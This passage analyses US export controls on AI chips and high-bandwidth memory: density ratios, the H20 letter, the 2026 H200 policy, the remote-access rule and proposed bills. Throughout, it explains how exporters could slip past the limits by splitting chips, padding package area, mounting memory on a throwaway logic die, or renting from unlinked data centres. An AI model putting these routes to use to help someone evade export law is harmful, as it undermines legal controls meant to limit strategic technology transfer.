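A stack needs a licence for China if the result is greater than 2, according to the control text in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. "Area" means the area of the package if the stack is inside one, and otherwise the area of the stack. Adding levels to a stack therefore doesn't increase the area, whereas exporters count every level of stacked logic when they calculate performance density.

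The areas below are approximate. When the rule came out, The Next Platform complained in *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* that outsiders did not know the exact figures.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Area (mm²) | Memory bandwidth density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, used on gaming cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 |

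The cutoff of 2 separates HBM from other memory but does not separate good HBM from bad. Akin's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls* quotes BIS as writing that "all HBM stacks currently in production" exceeded it. Only stacks below a higher cutoff, 3.3, can use a licence exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence. By these estimates, HBM2 is the only generation below 3.3.

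The exception covers American and allied companies that send memory to China to be packaged with a processor. They must ship it directly to the packaging site, and the finished product must normally stay below the limits in 3A090.a and .b. If the site does not belong to an American or allied company, it must send the finished products back, and the exporter must count the stacks in them. A shortfall of more than 1 per cent is a warning sign the exporter must resolve or report. On an order of 100,000 stacks, 1,000 stacks, enough for 125 processors with eight each, could go missing without triggering the warning.

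Splitting a stack into smaller ones doesn't avoid this control, because a half-size stack with half the bandwidth has the same ratio of bandwidth to area. The control also has no minimum bandwidth, so it has no equivalent of the gap below a TPP of 1,600.

In theory, a seller could get below the HBM density limit by adding empty area to the package. A 410 mm² package containing only one HBM3 stack would have a memory bandwidth density of just under 2 GB/s per mm². But HBM has to sit within a few millimetres of the processor, so the buyer would have to remove the stack from its package and remount it.

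A more practical route is to attach the memory to a weak processor. Once HBM is part of a larger product, BIS classifies the product rather than the memory, because it considers the controls on the larger product sufficient. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that a supplier had been sending Samsung's HBM to China on packages with a cheap logic die, joined with solder weak enough for the buyer to remove the memory. If the report is right, the logic die served only to change the product's classification.

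BIS introduced another area ratio in the same rule, for deciding which ordinary memory chips count as advanced. Its slides, *Revisions/Additions to Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), show that the old test used the name of the process node, 18 nm or less. The new one asks whether the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre or has memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres. (The note defining the ratio measures capacity in gigabytes, eight times larger than the gigabits in the cutoff. An exporter who followed it literally would get a result eight times too low.)

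### The H20 letter

Nvidia's H20 complied with every published limit when the US government restricted it in April 2025. BIS wrote to Nvidia to require a licence, which it can do without changing the control list. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments.

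The letter closed the largest gap in the density rule, which set no limit on memory. Adding silicon doesn't lower a chip's memory bandwidth, so a designer can't escape this kind of limit by making the die bigger.

The designer can split the bandwidth among more chips, though. Reuters later reported that the limit on memory bandwidth was 1.4 terabytes per second and that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with 1,398 gigabytes per second. Three of these have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20. Having to exchange results would make them generate text somewhat more slowly than their combined bandwidth suggests, but each chip can read its share of the model's weights at full speed.

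BIS never published its letter to Nvidia, which is a drawback of setting limits by letter. Nvidia knew what it could sell, and so did AMD, which received a similar letter for its MI308. Other chip designers had to guess from company filings and press reports.

In July 2025, Nvidia said that the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20, a slowed chip it had blocked in April. In August, the government agreed to do so for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-speed chip that has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, with the government taking 25 per cent, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

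### The H200 policy of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026 by opening case-by-case review to chips with TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that most other applications still face a presumption of denial, including those for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

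BIS named two chips that qualify. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X with 20,800 and 6,000. The MI325X's TPP was calculated from a rounded speed. AMD rates the chip at the same speed as the MI300X, which gives a TPP of 20,919, only 0.4 per cent below the limit of 21,000. BIS evidently chose that limit to let the MI325X through.

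Total DRAM bandwidth includes both HBM and ordinary memory, wherever the memory is located. The only exception is memory that the chip reaches over its interconnect, if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not limit it. A designer close to the 6,500 limit could therefore move some of the memory behind a fast interconnect, though the chip would take longer to reach it.

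The policy has no density test, so its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth don't prevent splitting. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and half that bandwidth, and would pass. Half a B300 would have a TPP of 28,000 because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia could get it below the limit of 21,000 by slowing 4-bit arithmetic by just over a quarter, leaving the 8-bit and 16-bit rates unchanged.

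Nvidia already sells smaller chips of the B200's generation. The RTX Pro 6000, a server card with a 750 mm² die, has a TPP of about 8,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 1,600 gigabytes per second. Each card is well within the limits, and four and a half of them match the TPP of a B200.

A density cutoff of 20 would have stopped the half-size B200 without affecting the chips BIS meant to allow. The H200 has a density of 19.4 and the MI325X about 8.7. The B200's density is at least 21.0, and halving the chip would not change it. The cutoff would not have stopped the RTX Pro 6000, whose density is about 10.7. It would also have left little room for error, since the H200 and the B200 have similar densities.

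BIS relies partly on sales conditions. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, although the operative text doesn't repeat that condition. The operative text does cap the total TPP of a given product shipped to China at half the total its maker has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American customers, so its allowance is zero. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China.

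Nvidia made the H20 for China and has sold few if any in the United States, so the H20 would apparently fail this test even though the much faster H200 passes.

The sales condition is a stronger barrier to splitting than it looks, because a half-size B200 would have to attract American buyers who can already get the full-size chip. But the cap applies to each product separately, so a company that sells several products in the United States can send China up to half as many of each, and the allowance grows with every American sale.

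### The remote access rule of November 2026

None of these limits affected a Chinese company that rented chips in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP.

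The density cutoffs affect this rule indirectly, because it counts only items that 3A090 (apart from HBM) and 4A090 already cover, as Morrison Foerster explain. Among those items, only TPP counts towards the threshold. Nvidia's A30 is in 3A090.b, so it counts, and about 4,500 of them reach the threshold. The H20 has nearly the same TPP, but its density of 2.91 keeps it outside the entry, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s without reaching the threshold. That is a large omission for customers who want to run models rather than train them.

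Splitting a chip gains nothing under 3A090 because the rule adds up the TPP of all the parts. Splitting the data centre is harder to prevent. BIS counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that their networks let them share work and copy data as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected providers, and each group of 700 would be below the threshold, equivalent to about 758 H200s.

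Even one such share, a cluster of 12,000,000 TPP, could train a good model of 2024. Running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit rate, it would take about 135 days to do the 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations that IFP estimates for training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. The rule is still a serious obstacle to training the largest models of 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications for remote access case by case. The rule exempts online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which BIS says do not pose the same threat. An operator that was already renting out more than the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence.

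### Bills that would fix the limits in law

BIS wrote all these limits into regulations or letters, and it can change them without Congress. In the January 2026 rule, it noted that it did not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. A statute that set the numbers would prevent BIS from loosening the limits quietly, but it would also make them harder to update, and the density cutoffs are already based on chips from 2020. A bill that simply referred to 3A090 would leave the limits as easy to update as they are now, but it would do little to stop BIS from loosening them quietly.

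The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chip companies to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Press accounts of the Senate text describe a definition of an advanced chip, written into the bill itself, that included a performance density of 3.2 and limits on TPP and bandwidth. The memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 gigabytes per second, the same figure reported for the H20 letter. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. A month later, BIS gave American buyers a similar priority in its H200 policy, under which exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order.

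The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would mainly give Congress the power to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. This check on BIS would apply whatever ratio BIS used to classify the chips.

The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power and leave the measurement of chips to the regulations. In early December 2026, the only statutory basis for the density cutoffs was still BIS's general powers.

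### The measures compared

The table includes the transistor limit that BIS gave chip factories in 2025 and the link limit that it dropped in 2023.

| Measure | Does it resist splitting? | Can spare area defeat it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | No | No | Memory and links |
| Performance density (2023) | Yes, down to a TPP of 1,600 | Yes, at the cost of more silicon | Memory and links |
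| Links of 600 GB per second (2022 to 2023) | No | No | Memory, and fast chips with slower links |
| Memory bandwidth density (2024) | Yes | On paper, with a larger package | HBM attached to a weak processor |
| Transistor count (2025) | Only within one package | No, extra logic raises the count | How fast the chip runs |
| H20 letter (2025) | No | No | Arithmetic |
| TPP of 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second (2026) | Only through the condition on American sales | No | Links |
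| 12,000,000 TPP of remote access (2026) | Yes for chips in 3A090, but not across unlinked data centres | Yes, by taking a chip out of 3A090 | Memory, and every chip outside 3A090 |

Among limits on individual chips, only the two ratios resist splitting, but a designer can lower either ratio by adding area to the chip. Adding area doesn't help a designer get under an absolute limit, but splitting the design into smaller chips does. BIS could address both weaknesses by pairing a ratio with an absolute limit, as it does with performance density and TPP, but it has not yet done this for a processor's memory bandwidth.

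### Proposed replacements

IFP's proposal to add memory bandwidth to the control parameters has the most evidence behind it. A laboratory can also measure bandwidth by running a program, without opening the chip's package. The argument against a simple bandwidth cap is that designers can quickly produce a chip just below it, as the RTX 6000D shows.

Regulators could instead divide a processor's memory bandwidth by the area of its logic. The result is 4.9 for the H20, 4.1 for the H100, 1.7 for the RTX 4090 gaming card and 1.0 for the L4, so a cutoff of 3 would restrict the H20 and H100, which use HBM, but not the other two. Splitting a design into smaller chips would not change the ratio, but a designer could lower it by adding silicon, as with performance density. The limit would also be stricter for small dies, because memory connects along the edge of a die and a small die has more edge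 relative to its area.

Capping the speed of links between chips failed to limit large chips, as the A800 and H800 showed. It might work better on small chips, because a buyer who replaces one large chip with ten small ones needs fast links to join them. Keeping links slow on chips with a TPP below 1,600 would make that gap in the controls less useful for training, but buyers could still run a separate copy of a small model on each chip.

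Regulators could also cap the amount of cache or other memory on the die, one of the architectural limits that Ning and Wentzlaff's approach would allow. A designer who adds cache to lower a chip's density would then gain less speed from the extra silicon.

A cap on cache would be hard to set because the H100 has 50 megabytes of main cache, while one of AMD's server processors, which is not an AI chip, has more than 1,100. BIS would have to apply the cap only to chips with fast matrix arithmetic. It would also have to define cache broadly enough to include the on-die memory in Groq's chips, which software manages directly. Even then, Groq's customers already spread a model over hundreds of chips, so a cap on each chip would mostly lead them to use more chips.

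The most direct way to counter splitting is to limit the total computing power a buyer or country can have. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed most countries 790 million TPP each through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Because the limit applied to total TPP, a buyer would have gained nothing by choosing smaller chips that 3A090 still covered. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, after chip companies and allied governments objected.

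Enforcing a quota requires counting chips after they are sold. A government can know how much computing power a country has only if it has records of every shipment, resale and rental, and smuggled chips would be missing from those records. Officials would also have to decide how small a chip can be and still count, which would bring back a floor like the one at 1,600. And a quota in TPP would undercount chips with fast memory, such as the H20.
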